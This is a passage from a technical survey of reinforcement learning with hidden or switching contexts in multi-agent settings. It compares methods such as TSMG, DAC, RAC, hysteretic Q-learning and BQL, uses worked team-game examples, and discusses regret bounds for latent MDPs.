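In their test, an agent moves left or right along a line for 20 steps, or pauses to measure its position. The hidden context determines which side of the line earns a reward and which side gives accurate measurements. Because the context determines both, the agent can infer where the reward is from how noisy its measurements are. Their method earned 10.6 points on average and ended with 0.02 bits of uncertainty about the context. POMCP, a standard planner for partially observable problems, lost 6.5 points and ended with a full bit of uncertainty, the same as at the start. A recurrent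 neural network, which keeps a memory of past inputs, lost 3.6 points and ended with 0.16 bits.

The problem is small, with one agent and two contexts that never change within an episode. Shi and colleagues leave the multi-agent case to future work. That case is harder because a teammate learning from shared rewards also learns from the agent's experiments and may change its policy as a result.

Like the influence function in the previous section, their method merges contexts that require similar behaviour. It treats two contexts as equivalent if the best policy for each loses at most a small amount ε in the other, and drops one from its list. The agent therefore avoids gathering information that would not affect its choice.

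### Detecting a change

Instead of asking which context applies, an agent can ask whether the current one still does. DiGiovanni and Tewari take this approach in their algorithm TSMG. It divides a long game into epochs, each with a minimum length, and the learner follows a single policy throughout an epoch. To choose that policy, it draws one possible opponent at random from its current belief and computes the best response to it. From the third epoch on, it first runs a test on the two latest epochs:

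1. For each state, compute how often the opponent chose each action in the latest epoch, as a share of all visits to that state. Do the same for the epoch before. If an epoch never reached a state, give every action an equal share.
2. For each state, add up the absolute differences between the two sets of shares.
3. If the largest of these sums is above a threshold, conclude that the opponent has changed, and reset the belief to the prior.

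The sum for a state ranges from 0, for identical behaviour, to 2, for two epochs with no action in common. If the partner in the team game changes from type A to type B exactly between two epochs, the expected sum is 0.7 + 0.7 + 0 = 1.4.

The change may also fall inside an epoch. If it comes halfway through, the shares for that epoch are about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, which differ by 0.7 from both the epoch before and the one after. If it comes near the end, the shares barely differ from those of the epoch before, but they differ by nearly the full 1.4 from those of the epoch after. Wherever the change falls, at least one of the two differences is 0.7 or more.

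For this reason, DiGiovanni and Tewari's analysis allows one missed comparison after a change but not two in a row, and it requires a threshold below half the size of the smallest change. The threshold must also be high enough that chance variation rarely exceeds it. Two epochs of 25 rounds each against an unchanged type A partner differ by about 0.23 on average, so a threshold of 0.5 would work well in this example.

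The experiments in the same paper use a threshold of 1.5, with epochs of at least 2,500 steps. The analysis allows a threshold of at most half the smallest change. No difference can exceed 2, so this limit is never above 1, and 1.5 is too high in any game. DiGiovanni and Tewari say that they did not take the value directly from the analysis, and that it gave reasonable rates of false alarms and misses in practice. In the team game, this threshold would never detect a change from type A to type B, even with unlimited data.

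The threshold is probably so high because some states are rare. In their two-action games, the state consists of each player's last two actions, so there are 16 states. A state that occurs once in each epoch contributes a difference of either 0 or 2, whether or not the opponent has changed. They also tried a test that pools data across states by comparing estimates of the opponent's parameters. It did better in two of their games, although they have no proof for it.

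The test uses the opponent's actions rather than the learner's rewards because the learner may follow a different policy in each epoch, which can change its rewards even when the opponent has not changed. The drawback is that a reset discards everything, so if the opponent returns to an earlier policy, the learner has to learn that policy again from scratch.

Mridul, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs*, keep a bank of known opponent policies and a trained response to each. At every step, rather than at the end of an epoch, their method computes an error for the policy the opponent is assumed to follow. The error is 1 minus the probability that this policy gives to the opponent's actual action. The method adds the error to a running total and subtracts a decay, so that ordinary randomness does not build up. If the total passes a threshold,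 the agent switches to the policy in the bank with the lowest running error.

In the team game, an agent that assumes its partner is type A has an average error of 0.34 per step with a type A partner and 0.83 with a type B partner. With a decay of 0.5 per step, the total error stays near zero with type A and grows by about 0.33 per step with type B. The total would then reach a threshold of 2 about six steps after the partner switches from A to B.

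If the assumed policy chooses all three actions with equal probability, the error is always two thirds, whatever the opponent does, so the agent cannot notice that the opponent has stopped playing at random. Bayes' rule avoids this problem because it compares the assumed policy with alternatives. For example, type B gives action 2 a probability of 0.8 instead of one third, so a run of 2s is evidence for type B. Mridul and colleagues recognise that policies close to uniform are hard to check, but they are discussing methods that count frequencies, which need many visits to the same state.

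### Learning the contexts from data

The methods so far need either a list of contexts or a view of the opponent's actions, and the fully decentralised agent has neither. Li and colleagues train a neural network to create the contexts. Their method, called Dynamics-Aware Context (DAC), works in four steps:

1. A sliding window holds the agent's last k transitions, each consisting of a state, the agent's action, the reward and the next state.
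2. A network called the encoder reads the window and outputs a probability for each of m possible contexts. The contexts are only numbered labels, and nobody tells the network what they should mean.
3. The method draws one label from these probabilities.
4. Another network, the decoder, receives the label together with the state and action of each transition in the window. It predicts each reward and each next state.

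Training reduces the decoder's squared prediction errors, which Li and colleagues call the reconstruction loss. The decoder already receives the states and the agent's actions as input, so the label helps only to predict what these leave unexplained. In a multi-agent environment, that includes the effect of the other agents.

Drawing a label normally obstructs training because networks learn from how small adjustments affect the error, and a small change in the probabilities either leaves the drawn label unchanged or replaces it with another. The Gumbel-Softmax technique avoids this problem by adding random noise to the encoder's score for each label and turning the results into weights that add up to 1, usually with most of the weight on one label. These weights change smoothly with the scores, so the training signal can pass from the decoder back to the encoder.

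A second loss term, a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the encoder's probabilities for the m labels are from being equal. It ranges from zero, when they are equal, to log m, when one label has probability 1. The term is meant to keep all the labels in use, but it also penalises confident predictions for individual windows, even when clear evidence justifies them. Li and colleagues give it a weight of only 0.001.

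The agent trains on stored experience, and the method infers a context label for each stored transition from the window around it. Transitions from an earlier period of the partner's behaviour can therefore stay in the store, where they provide data about another context without misleading the agent about the present.

The losses do not guarantee that a label stands for the partner's policy. For the team game, Li and colleagues use a window of one transition. The encoder takes the action and the reward as input, and the decoder has to reproduce the reward from the action and the label. Three labels are enough to do this without error, whether they represent the partner's action or the outcomes "matched", "clashed" and "missed each other". The loss is the same for both solutions, and the learned values from the previous section look like the second solution.

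A longer window would favour inferring the partner's policy rather than the outcome. If the partner always plays 2 while the agent tries 1, 2 and 3, the outcomes are a clash, a match and a miss. No single outcome label fits the whole window, but the label "partner plays 2" predicts all three rewards.

The squared errors also miss some differences that an agent could use. The best prediction under a squared error is an average, so the loss does not directly train the encoder to separate two contexts that have the same averages and differ only in how much the outcomes vary. The accurate and noisy sides of the line in the test by Shi and colleagues differ in this way.

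### How many contexts to allow

DAC needs the number of contexts in advance, whereas Ren and colleagues set only an upper limit and infer the number from the data. Their model has a set of parameters for each context, which a network uses to predict the mean and variance of the next state. It also has a table of switching probabilities with a hierarchical Dirichlet process prior.

This prior works like breaking a stick of length 1. The first context gets a random piece, the second a random piece of what remains, and so on, so later contexts tend to get very little. An additional "sticky" setting makes each context more likely to follow itself, so the model is less likely to treat an odd outcome as a switch.

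After learning, there are usually some contexts that the chain almost never visits. Ren and colleagues compute the long-run share of time the chain spends in each context and remove those below a threshold. They then add the probability of moving between two remaining contexts through removed ones to the probability of moving between them directly.

Suppose the carrier's model of the sweeper contains a light mode, a heavy mode and a spurious third mode. In light mode, the chain stays there with probability 0.90, moves to heavy mode with probability 0.09 and enters the third mode with probability 0.01. From the third mode, it moves to light or heavy mode with equal probability. Removing the third mode raises the probability of staying in light mode to 0.905 and of moving to heavy mode to 0.095.

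Ren and colleagues tested this on a simulated cart that must swing up and balance a pole. At random times, a fault reverses the effect of the agent's action, so there are two true contexts. When the upper limit on the number of contexts was between 4 and 10, the third most common context in the learned model took up less than 1% of the time, even when no contexts were removed. With a limit of 20, it took up 2.25%. They conclude that it is safe to set the limit too high.

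They also found that the method merged two real contexts when the fault halved the force of the action instead of reversing it. With a high removal threshold, only one meaningful context remained, and the agent still solved the task. The best direction to push is the same at half force, and half force was still strong enough. Shi and colleagues define this kind of equivalence, but here it came from the learning process instead of a rule. The experiments involved a single agent and few contexts, so they do not show how the method would perform with the many policies a learning teammate passes through.

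### Delay against noise

A sliding window drops old evidence, while the switching term in Bayes' rule gradually reduces its influence. The network that Hwang and colleagues built for fixed contexts instead turns each transition into a vector and sums these vectors over the whole history, so it does not suit an opponent that changes within an episode.

Li and colleagues illustrate the choice of window length with a test called Switching Wind. One agent moves along a line, and a hidden wind adds a random push to each step. The push averages 0 in calm weather, −1.5 in a headwind and 1.5 in a tailwind. An episode lasts 60 steps, and the wind changes every 20.

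With a window of one transition and three contexts, each learned context matched one kind of wind. With a window of five transitions and six contexts, the encoder used additional labels around the changes, where the window held steps from two kinds of wind, so these labels did not correspond to any real wind. Each change produces four mixed windows, so an episode has eight. When calm weather gives way to a headwind, for example, the average push in the window goes from 0 to −1.5 in steps of 0.3.

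In this test the shorter window looks better, but the test is easy. The three winds are far apart compared with the random variation, so a single step usually identifies the wind. There is also no second agent, and the encoder only labels what has just happened, with no decisions depending on the result.

Other agents usually give weaker evidence. In the team game, an agent that plays action 2 against a type B partner and judges from the last reward alone will take the partner for type A one time in ten, and learn nothing another one time in ten. If it instead compares the number of 6s and −12s in the last five rewards, it is wrong about 1% of the time and undecided about 2% of the time. But after a real change from B to A, the older rewards usually keep the count in favour of B for two rounds, and the agent notices the change in the third. Li and colleagues describe the same trade-off, in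 which a longer window smooths out noise and gives steadier contexts, while a shorter one reacts sooner but can be thrown off by outliers. They list the delay as a limitation and suggest adaptive window lengths as a next step.

The best window length also depends on how long a context lasts. Li and colleagues aim to handle contexts that change at every step or every few steps. If the other agents changed that often, the windows of 5 to 15 transitions used in all the larger tasks would nearly always contain several contexts. But in Li and colleagues' training procedure, every agent updates its networks only after an episode ends. The other agents' policies therefore stay almost constant during an episode, apart from any gradual reduction in random exploration, so the long windows do little harm.

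### Contexts from episode returns

If policies change only between episodes, the agent can use the whole episode as evidence. *In-Context Fully Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* makes this assumption in its method, Return-Aware Context (RAC). RAC uses the returns from training (the total reward of each episode) to distinguish the joint policies, and builds its contexts by dividing the range of returns into discrete values.

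Inferring the context from returns is much simpler than training an encoder, and it uses only the rewards every agent already receives. But a return is a coarse summary of an episode. In the team game, the return is the same whether both agents always play 2 or both always play 3, yet the partner's two policies require different responses. The return also depends on the agent's own actions. If the partner always plays 2, the agent gets a high return by playing 2 and a very low one by playing 1, so the same partner policy can produce different returns.

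### What each method must observe

The choice among these methods often depends on whether the agent can see what the others do.

| Method | What the agent observes | What it needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule, fixed context (Kwon and colleagues) | States, own actions, rewards | The dynamics and starting probability of each context |
| Belief over opponent types (Hernandez-Leal and Kaisers) | States, everyone's actions, own rewards | A list of types and an estimate of when they switch |
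| TSMG (DiGiovanni and Tewari) | States, everyone's actions | The rules of the game, a family of opponent policies and a threshold |
| Running error (Mridul and colleagues) | States, the opponent's actions | A bank of opponent policies with a response to each |
| DAC (Li and colleagues) | States, own actions, shared rewards | The number of contexts and the window length |
| Markov chain of contexts (Ren and colleagues) | States, own actions | An upper limit on the number of contexts |
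| RAC (*In-Context Fully Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*) | States, own actions, shared rewards | Joint policies that change only between episodes |

In some games, a fully decentralised agent can use even the methods that depend on the opponent's actions. An agent that knows the payoffs of the team game and plays action 2 or 3 can infer the partner's action from the reward, because −12, 6 and 0 each match only one partner action. It could then run the test from TSMG on the inferred actions. If it plays action 1, a reward of −12 matches two partner actions. The ambiguity grows quickly with more teammates. Five partners with three actions each have 243 joint actions, and the agent can seldom tell from a single shared reward which one occurred.

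## Choosing actions when the context is uncertain

An agent that can label its past transitions with contexts can learn how good each action is in each context. But it has to choose its next action before it knows which context applies.

### A value for each context

The context-based value function Q(s, a, c) is an ordinary Q-table with one extra index. It estimates the long-run reward for taking action a in state s while context c applies. Li and colleagues train theirs, a neural network, towards the usual Q-learning target, with a context on both sides. For a table, the update is:

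Q(s, a, c) ← Q(s, a, c) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′, c′) − Q(s, a, c) ]

The maximum is over the next action a′, and c′ is the context of the next step. Suppose the carrier values the short aisle at 9 in light mode and the long aisle at 6 in either mode, and α is 0.1. The carrier tries the short aisle in light mode, but the sweeper blocks it and the carrier loses 2 points. If the sweeper is still in light mode at the next attempt, the target is −2 + 0.9 × 9 = 6.1, and the estimate drops from 9 to 8.71. If the sweeper has changed to heavy mode, the best next action is the long aisle, so the target is −2 + 0.9 × 6 = 3.4, and the estimate drops to 8.44.

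The labels also keep old experience usable. Jiang and Lu point out in *I2Q* that without them, the stored transitions look as if they came from a partner following the average of all its past policies, a policy nobody ever played. With labels, each transition updates only the entry for its own context, so the carrier still has its light-mode estimates when the sweeper returns to light mode. This depends on correct labels, because a heavy-mode transition labelled as light lowers the light-mode estimate.

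By taking the best action for c′, the update also assumes that the agent will know the next context when it next acts. A carrier that returns to the shelf after being blocked may not know whether the sweeper has changed mode, and may choose the wrong aisle. Q(s, a, c) is therefore somewhat too high for an agent that has to guess.

How the context enters a neural network also matters. The simplest way is to add it to the inputs. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* instead uses a hypernetwork, a second network that reads the context and produces some of the first network's weights. The paper argues that an added input tends to blur contexts that need opposite actions. In a test on simulated machines, some with reversed or swapped controls, the hypernetwork method had to infer the context but still scored 11.5% higher on average than a method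 that received the true context as an added input. Li and colleagues use a hypernetwork in the team game and add the context as an input in their StarCraft tasks.

### Acting before the label arrives

DAC infers the context of a step from a window that ends with that step's reward and next state, so the label isn't available when the agent chooses the action. The agent can reuse the last label, which is reasonable if contexts last for many steps, or it can maintain a belief over contexts and use that to choose.

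The three partner types from the team game show how the choices differ. Types A, B and C favour actions 1, 2 and 3 respectively, which gives the agent these expected rewards:

| Agent's action | Type A | Type B | Type C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −10 | −10 |
| 2 | −9 | 3.6 | −0.6 |
| 3 | −9 | −0.6 | 3.6 |

**Act on the most likely context.** The agent picks the best action for the context with the highest belief. This works when one context is nearly certain. If the beliefs in A, B and C are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the agent assumes type A and plays action 1, which has an expected reward of 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 10 = −4.4, even though action 2 has a higher expected reward of −2.7. The rule ignores the 60% chance that the partner is not type A and how much reward a mistake would lose. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* also warns that when the agent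 infers the context from a short, noisy window, a small error can trigger the wrong mode and make behaviour unstable.

**Weighting values by the belief.** For each action, the agent sums b(c) Q(s, a, c) over all contexts, then picks the action with the highest sum. At the same belief, it plays action 2 or 3. For a single round with a correct belief, no rule does better. In a longer task, the values it averages already assume that the agent will know every later context, so the rule never gives up reward to learn the context. The agent should average values rather than actions, because if one context calls for steering left around an obstacle and the other for steering right, the average action is to drive straight into it.

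In Thompson sampling, the agent draws one context at random according to its belief and acts as if it were true. At the belief above, it plays action 1 in 40% of rounds and scores −3.4 on average, compared with −2.7 for belief weighting. However, it keeps testing every context it considers possible, and does so less often as its belief becomes more certain. This testing helps only if the context lasts long enough for the agent to use what it learns, which is why TSMG keeps each sampled opponent for a whole epoch. Thompson sampling also overlooks safe compromises. Suppose the team game had a fourth action that gave 2 points whatever the partner did. At this belief it would be the best choice by a wide margin, but the agent would never play it because it is not the best response to any of the three types.

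The agent can plan over its beliefs by treating them as part of the state and choosing the action with the highest expected reward over all future rounds, taking into account what it will learn. Suppose its beliefs in A, B and C are 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26, and it has two rounds left with the same partner. In the first round, action 1 has the higher expected reward, −3.28 against −3.54 for action 2. But action 2 reveals more about the partner, so the expected reward in the second round is 1.62 after action 2 and only 0.85 after action 1. Over both rounds, action 2 is better by about half a point.

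Planning of this kind is optimal if the agent knows the dynamics of each context and the switching rule, which a fully decentralised learner does not. It also takes a lot of computation. The team game has eight combinations of action and reward in each round, so looking ten rounds ahead means considering over a billion histories, although many of them lead to the same belief if the partner never changes.

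A neural network can learn to do something similar without computing a belief. Weis, Wołczyk and Nasser (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained sequence models, which read the history of the interaction, against a diverse set of co-players. The trained agents adapted to each co-player within an episode and approached a best response, with no change to their weights. This presumably works better when a new co-player closely resembles those in training.

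### Why a good joint action looks bad

All of these rules rank actions by how well they do against the partner's current or likely behaviour. When the whole team is still learning, this can lead everyone into a poor habit. Suppose the partner in the team game plays action 1 with probability p and divides the rest evenly between actions 2 and 3. The agent's expected rewards are:

- action 1: 8p − 12(1 − p) = 20p − 12
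- action 2 or 3: −12p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 15p

Action 1 is better only if 35p exceeds 15, so p must be greater than 3/7, or about 43%. Two learners that start by choosing actions at random each play action 1 a third of the time. Both find actions 2 and 3 more rewarding, so they play action 1 less, which makes it an even worse choice for the other. They end up with a reward of 6 when 8 was available, as independent Q-learning did in the experiment by Li and colleagues.

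Random exploration does not help the agents escape this outcome. Suppose the partner has come to prefer action 2 but still chooses at random with probability ε, so that it plays action 1 with probability ε/3. Action 1 is then worth at most −5.3 to the agent, while action 2 is worth 6 − 8ε, which is never less than −2. An agent with a perfect belief about the context would make the same choice, because actions 2 and 3 are the best responses to a partner that plays at random.

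Researchers call this relative overgeneralisation: an agent undervalues a good cooperative action because its teammates often fail to play their part. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) traces the term to work on cooperative evolutionary algorithms. It gives a milder game, in which the reward is 3 for a match on the best action, −6 for a mismatch involving it, and 0 otherwise. The threshold there is 2/5, still above the 1/3 that random play provides. The problem is not specific to Q-learning. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) reports results for learners that adjust their action probabilities directly in a well-known test called the climbing game. The first update already pushed them towards an inferior joint action, and after ten updates they had settled on one worth 7. Learners with an optimistic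 update found the best joint action.

*Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012) treats this as one of several separate obstacles to coordination. Non-stationarity is another, and a method that solves one may not solve the other.

### Assuming that teammates will do their part

DAC deals with the timing problem and relative overgeneralisation at once by dropping the belief altogether. It ranks each action by its highest value over all contexts, which Li and colleagues call the optimistic marginal value:

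φ(s, a) = max Q(s, a, c), with the maximum over contexts c

In the team game, the first agent's learned values of φ are 8.03, 5.96 and 5.95, close to the best rewards that each action can lead to (8, 6 and 6). The second agent learned almost the same values, so both choose action 1 and earn 8. RAC, which builds its contexts from episode returns, also uses an optimistic marginal value.

The method succeeds here partly because its learned contexts group outcomes by reward rather than representing the partner's actions or policies. An optimist needs to know only the best reward that each action has led to, and one context, in which the agents matched, contains that reward for all three actions. Contexts that represented the partner's policies could do worse. If the partner went from random play to always playing action 2, action 1 would have a best value of −5.3 and action 2 a best value of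 6, so the optimist would choose action 2. The optimist would choose action 1 only if the partner in some context played it more than 90% of the time, because the expected reward of action 1, 20p − 12, exceeds 6 only when p is above 0.9.

The accuracy of the optimistic values depends on the experience used to learn them, so DAC uses a different rule during training. At each step, the agent either draws a context uniformly from the list and takes the best action for it, or takes a purely random action, which it does less often over time. Drawing a context resembles Thompson sampling, but the draw ignores the evidence about which context applies. Its purpose is to try actions that would be best in at least one context.

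In the learned values for the team game, action 1 is best in the context where the agents matched and in the one where they clashed, where its value is −11 against −12. In the other two contexts, action 2 or 3 is best. An agent that samples uniformly from these four contexts therefore plays action 1 half the time, which is above the threshold of 3/7. These values are from the end of training, so they do not explain how the agents first found the match. Li and colleagues also tested a version that always followed φ during training. It did about as well on simple tasks but worse on complex ones, so sampling appears to matter more in harder tasks.

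### What optimism costs

An optimist does well if its teammates are also optimists or can still learn. But its partner may have finished learning and always play action 2, perhaps because another company built it and will not change it. The agent could then earn 6 in every round by playing action 2, but it plays action 1 and loses 12. The agent does not learn from these losses because each −12 belongs to the context in which the agents clashed, where the value of action 1 is already about −11, so the highest value for action 1 remains 8.03.

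The carrier has the same problem, and its sweeper has no reason to help because the two do not share a reward. An optimistic carrier always gives the short aisle its light-mode value, so it keeps to that aisle even in heavy mode, when the long one is better. When a rival wants the agent to fail, an optimistic agent is in effect assuming that the rival will make the mistake that helps the agent most.

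Random rewards can also make optimistic values too high. Suppose that in the team game, both agents playing action 3 now gives them either 14 or −2, with equal probability. The average is still 6, so both should still play action 1. But if the window holds only one transition, as in Li and colleagues' version of the game, the encoder can assign the reward of 14 its own context. The optimistic value of action 3 then approaches 14, both agents choose it, and they earn 6 on average when they could earn 8. A longer window reduces the risk because one label has to account for several rewards.

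The same thing happens when a hidden condition of the environment changes. In Li and colleagues' test with switching winds, a tailwind is one of the contexts, so an agent that maximised over contexts would always plan for a tailwind, although the wind, unlike a teammate, will not learn to cooperate.

According to *A study of FMQ heuristic in cooperative multi-agent games*, one of the main difficulties in games with random rewards is telling whether a poor reward came from bad coordination or from noise. FMQ (Frequency Maximum Q value) approaches this by counting how often an action's best reward occurs. In the modified team game, two agents who match on action 3 receive a reward of 14 only half the time. A learner could in principle notice this, but it sees only the rewards, and the 14 also becomes rarer when its partner fails to match.

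Optimistic agents can also fail to coordinate when two joint actions are equally good. If the team game had only actions 2 and 3, both would have an optimistic value of 6, but the agents would earn 0 if one chose 2 and the other 3. Jiang and Lu suggest adding a small, fixed, random bonus to each transition so that a single joint policy is best, with the bonus sized so that the agents lose no more than a set tolerance. All agents need the same bonuses, so they must agree on them beforehand.

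### Other ways to be optimistic

Several older methods are optimistic without using contexts. Lauer and Riedmiller (2000), in *An Algorithm for Distributed Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, introduced distributed Q-learning, in which estimates can only go up:

Q(s, a) ← max( Q(s, a), r + γ max Q(s′, a′) )

In the team game, the estimates reach 8, 6 and 6 as soon as each match has occurred once. Jiang and colleagues note that the method finds the optimal joint policy in deterministic environments, where the same joint action always has the same result, but fails in random ones. In the modified game, a single reward of 14 would permanently set the estimate for action 3 to 14.

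Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2007), in *Hysteretic Q-Learning*, softened the rule. Their learner lowers its estimates too, but more slowly than it raises them, by a factor λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0 it is distributed Q-learning, and with λ = 1 it is ordinary Q-learning. Against a partner that plays at random in the team game, the estimates settle where the upward and downward corrections balance:

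- action 1: (8 − 24λ) / (1 + 2λ)
- action 2 or 3: (6 − 12λ) / (1 + 2λ), if λ is below one half

Action 1 therefore scores highest only if λ is less than 1/6. Li and colleagues set λ to 0.01 for this game, which gives about 7.6 for action 1 and 5.8 for the others. For larger tasks they tried five values between 0.01 and 0.7 and kept the best, because the right amount of optimism depends on the penalties and noise in each task.

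Unlike DAC, a hysteretic learner eventually gives up on a partner that won't change its action. With λ = 0.01 and a step size of 0.1, each loss of 12 lowers the estimate of 7.6 by about 0.02. After roughly 100 such losses in a row, the learner switches to action 2 and earns 6. Li and colleagues argue that such optimistic updates also overestimate values when a neural network replaces the table. They argue that DAC avoids this because it learns ordinary values within each context and is optimistic only afterwards. That removes one source of error, but a maximum over many uncertain estimates is still biased upwards, and the bias grows with the number of contexts.

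I2Q, Jiang and Lu's method, avoids relying on the other agents' actions in a different way. Each agent learns the value of moving from one state to another, Q(s, s′), regardless of whose actions caused the move. This value does not depend on the other agents' policies, so all the stored transitions remain valid. A second network then predicts the best next state that each of the agent's own actions can lead to, and the agent learns its action values as if that state always followed. The method requires the next state to reflect what the team did, and in Jiang and Lu's test games each joint action leads to its own next state.

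In a random environment, the best next state may be best only by luck. Jiang and Lu bound the resulting error by

Δr / (1 − γ) × (1 − P) / (1 − γP)

where Δr is the difference between the largest and smallest reward, and P is the probability that the best next state really follows when the others cooperate. If P is 1, the error is zero. If P is 0.8 and γ is 0.9, the bound is about 7.1 times Δr. No two discounted totals can differ by more than 10 times Δr at that γ, so the bound allows a very large error. Jiang and Lu expect less in practice because they also train the second network to stay close to next states that occur often. Zhu and colleagues estimate the range of possible next states instead, draw several samples from it and learn from the one with the highest value. They too concentrate on deterministic environments.

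Best Possible Q-learning (BQL) separates luck from cooperation. It also only ever raises its estimates, but its target is an average:

Q(s, a) ← max( Q(s, a), E[ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ] )

The expectation E averages an action's outcomes under one possible joint policy of the other agents, and the method draws a different joint policy each time. Lucky and unlucky outcomes under the same policy cancel out, so the maximum applies only to what the others might choose to do. In the modified team game, action 3 is worth 6 with a partner that always plays 3, and action 1 is worth 8 with a partner that always plays 1, so the agent correctly prefers action 1. According to Jiang and colleagues, BQL converges to the optimal joint policy even in random environments if the agent can sample every possible set of local dynamics.

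To compute that average, the agent needs its experience sorted by the others' joint policy, which it cannot see. The practical version of BQL keeps all its experience together, unsorted, and relies on that mixture to supply different dynamics. Contexts that represented joint policies would sort the experience correctly, but labels that group outcomes by reward would again separate the lucky results from the rest.

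## What can be proved about learning with hidden or switching contexts

Q-learning's convergence theorem does not apply while other agents keep learning, so methods based on contexts need separate guarantees. Most existing guarantees bound the regret, which is the reward an agent loses compared with a benchmark. The choice of benchmark matters because even a perfect learner's regret never stops growing against a demanding one.

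### Against an agent that is told the context

Hallak and colleagues compare their learner with an agent that knows the context from the first step of every episode. They point out that regret against this agent always grows in proportion to the number of episodes, because even an experienced learner loses reward while it works out each new context.

The team game shows how large this loss can be. Suppose that in every episode the partner is type A or type B with equal probability, and the agent knows how both types behave but not which one it faces. Its best opening move is action 2, which earns −2.7 points on average. An agent that knew the type would earn 4 points against A and 3.6 against B, or 3.8 on average. Not knowing the type therefore loses the agent an average of 6.5 points in the first round of each episode, and at least 6,500 points over 1,000 episodes. The loss disappears only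 if the first state reveals the context or the same opening move is best in every context.

Hallak and colleagues' algorithm sorts past episodes into groups, builds one model per group, explores at the start of each new episode, assigns it to a group and then plays the best policy for that group. If the models are roughly right and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected loss per episode is at most

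δ × T + (1 − δ) × (t + ζ)

Here T is the average length of an episode, δ the chance of choosing the wrong group, t the average number of exploration steps and ζ the loss from small errors in the model. With T = 100, δ = 5%, t = 10 and ζ = 1, the limit is 5 + 0.95 × 11, or about 15 points. More data reduces δ and ζ but not the ten steps of exploration.

A fairer benchmark is the best agent that knows the dynamics and probability of every context, but not which one currently applies. That agent also loses 6.5 points in the opening round, so a learner can come to match its performance. Hallak and colleagues mention this benchmark but leave the choice to later work.

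### How expensive a hidden opponent can be

Kwon and colleagues use the fairer benchmark for latent MDPs, in which the environment draws one of M MDPs at the start of each episode and keeps it until the end. They ask how many episodes a learner needs to find a policy within ε of the best one. With S states and A actions, the answer in the worst case is at least of the order of

(SA/M)^M / ε²

If S × A is 50, the numerator is 625 for two contexts, 100,000 for five and about 9.8 million for ten. The theorem supports only these numbers, not the larger ones given by the simpler expression (SA)^M in the paper's abstract, which would be 2,500 for two contexts and about 310 million for five.

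The proof constructs a kind of combination lock. Suppose a coin flip decides which of two guards controls a storeroom with a ten-key pad, and the carrier cannot see which guard is on duty. Guard 1 opens the door only if the carrier presses 7, and then hands over a box only if the carrier presses 3. Guard 2 opens the door for any key except 7 and never hands over a box.

Whichever key the carrier presses first, the door opens half the time, so the first key reveals nothing about the code. Only the sequence 7, 3 earns a box, and all wrong sequences look the same. The carrier has to search through 100 sequences, trying each one several times because Guard 1 is on duty only half the time. If it learned after each episode which guard had been there, it could find the first key in at most ten attempts during Guard 1's shifts and the second in at most ten more.

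With five guards and a five-key code, there are 100,000 sequences. To make the bound depend on the number of states, Kwon and colleagues replace each keypad with a small tree of states, which gives the learner about SA/M choices at each stage. *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs* (2024) restates the result in a slightly weaker form that needs only one more state than there are contexts. With five contexts, six states and ten actions, a learner still needs on the order of 10,000 samples, and because the environment is tiny, the difficulty comes from the hidden contexts.

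The bound also applies to opponents, because any set of M MDPs can be written as a game in which the opponent has M actions and an opponent of type m always plays action m. A learner that saw those actions would know the type after one step, and the problem would split into M ordinary MDPs. A fully decentralised agent doesn't see them, so it still faces the bound. But the bound is a worst case, and few real opponents have types that are so hard to tell apart.

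For a long time, nobody knew whether learning could be even harder than this. Without special assumptions, the known algorithms could need about A^H episodes, where H is the length of an episode, or 10^20 episodes with ten actions and 20 steps. *RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable* (Kwon, Mannor and colleagues, 2024) gave the first algorithm that avoids this exponential growth with H without assuming anything about how the contexts differ. For a fixed number of contexts M, the number of episodes it needs is a polynomial in S and A raised to the power M, which matches the lower bound up to the polynomial.

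The algorithm keeps a set of all the models that fit the data well. It looks for a policy for which two models in the set make different predictions, runs policies built from it to collect new data, and discards the models that no longer fit. When there is no such policy, it returns the best policy of any remaining model. The proof measures how much the data from one policy reveals about another. This analysis only involves visits to at most 2M − 1 state-action pairs within an episode, or three when there are two contexts, so the exponent depends on the number of contexts and not on the length of the episode.

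These results count episodes, not computing time. Even when every context's dynamics are known, finding the exact best policy is PSPACE-hard, which the 2021 paper credits to Steimle, Kaufman and Denton. This means the problem is at least as hard as any that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and such problems are believed to take exponential time. Approximate planning is easier when there are few contexts, because one standard method takes time that grows exponentially in M but only linearly in S, A and H.

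An agent can also ignore the history and choose actions from the current state alone. If rewards are never negative and the M contexts are equally likely, the best such policy earns at least 1/M of the optimum, because the agent can always play the best response to the context with the highest achievable reward. This guarantees half the optimum with two opponent types, but only a tenth with ten.

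### When contexts are easy to tell apart

An agent needs much less experience to learn if it can find out which context it faced, even afterwards. Kwon and colleagues show that if the learner sees the context at the end of each episode, regret is at most of the order of HS√(MAN), where N is the total number of actions taken. The learner keeps separate counts for each context. Running four times as many episodes doubles this bound, so the bound on average loss per episode halves. Game servers that show the opponent's name after a match provide roughly this information, if each name stands for one fixed policy.

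If the context is hidden, the learner can infer it from the episode, as long as the contexts differ enough. The paper's condition is that, for every state and action, the outcome probabilities under any two contexts differ by at least δ in total. The same regret bound then holds for episodes whose length grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. However, the required length also grows as 1/δ⁴, so halving δ makes the required episodes 16 times as long.

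This condition is strict because it must hold for every state and every action. In the team game, types A and B differ by 1.4 in total when the agent plays action 2, but types B and C do not differ at all when it plays action 1. The carrier's long aisle is the same in both of the sweeper's modes. Both examples therefore violate the condition, as will most environments in which an opponent is present only some of the time. Earlier work, including that of Hallak and colleagues, required a difference for only some states and actions, but needed episodes long enough to visit everything many times.

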